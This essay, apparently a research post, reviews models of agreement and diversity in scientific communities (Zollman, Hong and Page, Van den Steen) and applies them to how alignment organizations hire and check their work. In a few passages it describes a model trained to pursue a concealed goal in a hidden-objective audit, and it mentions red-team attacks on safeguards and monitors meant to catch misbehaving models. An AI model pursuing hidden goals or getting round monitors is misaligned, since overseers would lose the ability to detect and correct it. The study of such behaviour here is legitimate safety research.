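In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman modeled a similar problem among scientists who are all equally willing to follow the evidence. Each scientist chooses between an established method with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. She uses the method she thinks is better, then updates her opinion based on her own results and those of the colleagues she hears from.

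Suppose the established method works half the time, and the new one works either 60% or 40% of the time. Three researchers put the probability that the new method is better at 60%, 65% and 70%, so each tries it ten times. The new method does work 60% of the time, but the first researcher is unlucky and has only three successes, while the others have five each.

By Bayes' rule, each success raises the odds that the new method is better by a factor of 1.5, and each failure lowers them by the same factor. If the researchers pool their results, their 13 successes and 17 failures divide the odds by about 5. Their confidence falls to 23%, 27% and 32%, and all three go back to the established method. Since that method's success rate is already known, they learn nothing about the new one by using it, and they never discover their mistake.

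If each researcher had seen only her own results, the first would have given up, but the other two would have had no reason to change their minds. They would have kept testing and would probably have discovered that the new method was better.

Zollman found that fully connected groups reached agreement sooner, but sparsely connected ones were more likely to agree on the right answer. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), he illustrated the danger of agreeing too soon with the history of stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study using a stain that did not reveal the bacteria found none in samples from more than 1,000 patients' stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria caused ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize for it.

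Zollman also found that strong initial opinions could protect a well-connected group, because stubborn members kept testing an unpopular method for longer. But stubborn members who heard from few colleagues could disagree indefinitely. He concluded that a group benefits from disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test the options and then ends.

Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested how general the result was in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They found that limiting communication helps only when learning is hard, meaning that the group is small, the methods differ little, and each scientist collects little data. Otherwise, well-connected groups are about as likely to be right as less connected ones, and they reach an answer sooner.

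Sharing evidence is dangerous only when a run of bad luck can outweigh everything else the group knows. In the example above, the three researchers run ten trials each and have about a 5% chance of results bad enough to make them all give up in the first round. If each ran 100 trials, the chance would be about one in 10,000.

### Whether diversity beats ability

People who argue for varied teams often cite Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In its simulation, problem solvers search a ring of 2,000 points for the one with the highest value. Each follows a rule, such as checking the points 2, 5 and 11 steps ahead, and moves whenever one of them has a higher value. When none does, a problem solver with a different rule takes over.

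Hong and Page compared teams of the best individual searchers with randomly picked teams. The random teams found slightly better solutions on average. The best individuals tended to use similar search rules, so they got stuck in the same places.

They also proved that a sufficiently large random team, drawn from a large enough population, will almost certainly do better than an equally large team of the best individuals. This holds if no individual always finds the best solution but, wherever one person gets stuck, somebody in the population can find an improvement.

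In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem is close to trivial and has little to do with diversity as people ordinarily understand it. The proof lets the population grow until the team of the best individuals consists of copies of one person. In the ring example, there are 1,320 possible rules for searchers who look up to 12 steps ahead, so a population of a million would contain about 760 copies of each. The ten best searchers would almost certainly all have the same rule and get stuck in the same places. The random team wins because the assumptions guarantee that somebody can always improve on a bad answer.

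Thompson's criticism applies to the theorem more than to the simulation, in which the best searchers have similar rules but are not copies. But the simulation also depends on an unusual problem, in which the values on the ring are random, so there is no particular reason for a rule that works well in one place to work well elsewhere. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and colleagues gave neighbouring points more similar values and found that teams of the best searchers then often did better. An alignment organization can infer from Hong and Page that ten experts who all get stuck at the same point are less useful as a team than their individual records suggest, but not that it should prefer a varied team to an expert one.

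### What an organization gains from agreement

These models leave out the ordinary benefits of working with people who agree. Van den Steen, who modelled how firms come to share beliefs, examined the effects in *Culture Clash* (2010). In his model, managers delegate more to employees who share their beliefs and spend less time monitoring them. These employees work harder and are more satisfied. Colleagues who share beliefs coordinate faster, communicate more and spend less effort trying to influence one another's decisions.

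Shared beliefs increase effort because people work harder on plans they expect to succeed. An employee who gives a plan an 80% chance of success expects four times as much from carrying it out as one who gives it a 20% chance. The studies of procurement officers and campaign letters suggest this kind of benefit is real, though they measured shared politics, not shared predictions.

However, people who agree also experiment less and collect less information. In the earlier example, the manager is 80% sure that approach A is the right one. Suppose a test could show which approach works before an employee chooses between A and B. If the employee also favours A, the manager expects the test to raise the chance of success from 80% to 100%. If he favours B, she expects it to raise the chance from 20% to 100%, so the test is worth four times as much to her when they disagree.

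When one employee favours option A and another favours option B, both want a test, since each expects it to prove him right. Two employees who both favour A may skip the test and start work. This saves time if A is the right choice, but if it isn't, they find out later, or in alignment research perhaps not at all.

### What carries over to alignment research

All these models assume that people eventually find out whether they are right. Alignment researchers can do so on some questions, such as whether an attack makes an AI model ignore its safeguards, or whether a monitor catches a model trained to misbehave. But they cannot run repeated trials to find out whether a method would control a system far more capable than any that exists, and a failure might leave nobody to learn from it.

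Hong and Page's argument applies best to work with quick feedback. In their model, everyone recognizes a better solution as soon as someone finds it. This is roughly true of attacks on an AI model, so a red team whose members think differently should find more weaknesses than one whose members all try the same tricks. The assumption fails in disputes about whether good behaviour in current models is evidence about later ones, where a newcomer may have the right answer but her colleagues have no agreed way to recognize it.

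March's warning applies only in part. If recruits adopt the official view quickly, an organization will lose whatever they knew that contradicted it, whether or not feedback is available. But the organization he describes learns from dissenters because it can identify the members who are right most often. A laboratory cannot do this for the largest risks. It may learn instead from people who are senior or persuasive, or who have been right about other things, so keeping dissenters is necessary for correcting a mistake but may not be enough.

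Alignment seems to meet the narrow conditions that Rosenstock and colleagues describe. Data are scarce, few people work on any one agenda, and nobody expects early results to clearly distinguish a good approach from a bad one. Researchers also post their findings online within days, so a disappointing result could discourage everyone at once. The small number of people working on theory is therefore a reason for concern, although slow progress and lack of funding may explain it better than researchers dismissing theory too soon.

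However, the scientists in Zollman's model agree about what each result means, while alignment researchers often don't. This disagreement helps keep the field from abandoning an agenda too early, because the agenda's supporters can explain away a bad result. It also makes it more likely that camps will go on disagreeing because no evidence can settle the matter. More varied beliefs would not solve that problem, so the field would need better tests.

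How much disagreement is useful also depends on how much time there is, because sparsely connected groups take longer to agree and Van den Steen's like-minded teams act sooner. Someone who expects AGI within two years may reasonably accept a higher risk of error in return for speed, while someone who expects it in 2045 has time to let several groups work separately. Researchers disagree about when AGI will arrive, so an organization that hires people with the same forecast is also settling how much disagreement it thinks it has time for.

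### How well the remedies work

The models suggest that organizations should employ some people who disagree, and the experimental evidence for this is fairly good. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. Each person had only part of the information, and the best candidate stood out only when the group combined it. Groups that began by agreeing on a worse candidate hardly ever chose the best one, while groups that began with some disagreement chose it more often, even if no member had favoured it at first.

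A single dissenter helped about as much as complete disagreement, so employers may need only one or two sceptics per team. But strict screening can make even that difficult. In the earlier mission-test example, a staff of forty had about one strong sceptic, so most teams would have none.

Asking a loyal employee to play devil's advocate seems a poor substitute for real dissent. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that people came up with more original ideas when they faced someone who really disagreed than when they faced someone playing devil's advocate. This supports the ConcernedEAs' wish for advocates who believe what they argue. In both experiments, though, people met briefly and had no careers at stake. A researcher who has to contradict her manager every month for three years may stop doing so or leave.

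Outside review lets an organization hear objections without employing the people who make them, but it catches fewer mistakes than one might hope. Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect?*, put nine major errors into papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for a medical journal. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine in the first paper, and training them made little difference.

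Reviewers also have biases. Borjas and Breznau describe an older experiment in which psychologists judged one of two versions of a paper about student activists. Both versions described the same study, but in one the activists had better well-being than other students and in the other they had worse. Left-leaning psychologists rated the paper higher when the activists had better well-being. Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, ran a randomized experiment with 2,425 economists in 19 countries and found that the economists agreed less with a statement when it seemed to come from someone outside the mainstream. A safety organization that sends its work to friends at a similar organization may therefore get little protection from shared mistakes.

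Hiding the results from reviewers could help. In Breznau's immigration experiment, reviewers saw only a description of each team's method and gave the highest average marks to teams with moderate views on immigration. They may have preferred conventional methods, as Borjas and Breznau acknowledge. Some psychology journals go further and decide whether to publish a study before anyone has collected the data. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel and colleagues found that 44% of such papers confirmed their main hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Researchers may choose this format for riskier ideas, but a gap this large suggests that ordinary publication hides many negative results. Alignment researchers could adopt the format for experiments on deception, where critics already fear that people who expect rogue AI read too much into ambiguous behaviour.

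In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree design a study together and say in advance what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this on AI risk in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with strong records. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20%, and the sceptics at about 0.1%.

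After weeks of discussion, neither group had moved much towards the other. They agreed on some events that would count as evidence, but even the most informative of those that could happen by 2030 would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The discussions did help explain the disagreement. The two groups' views were much closer about the very long run, and differed mainly on how quickly AI would change the world and how strong the evidence should be before anyone accepts an alarming forecast. A laboratory in which everyone is worried would have difficulty discovering how much its own views depend on these two judgments.

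Researchers can also create the feedback that the field lacks. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams who did not know the goal to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which had less access to the model and its training data, failed. A test like this has a right answer, so it can show that a method doesn't work even when everyone at the lab likes it. However, a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

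Donors can protect variety across the field by funding groups that do not depend on the same leaders. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2019) offer indirect evidence in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* After eminent life scientists died early, their collaborators published less in the area, while outsiders published more, and the outsiders' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge leading figures who were still alive. But biologists can usually tell within a few years whether a newcomer's idea works. Donors in alignment would have to support unpopular groups for longer, with less assurance that the groups were right.
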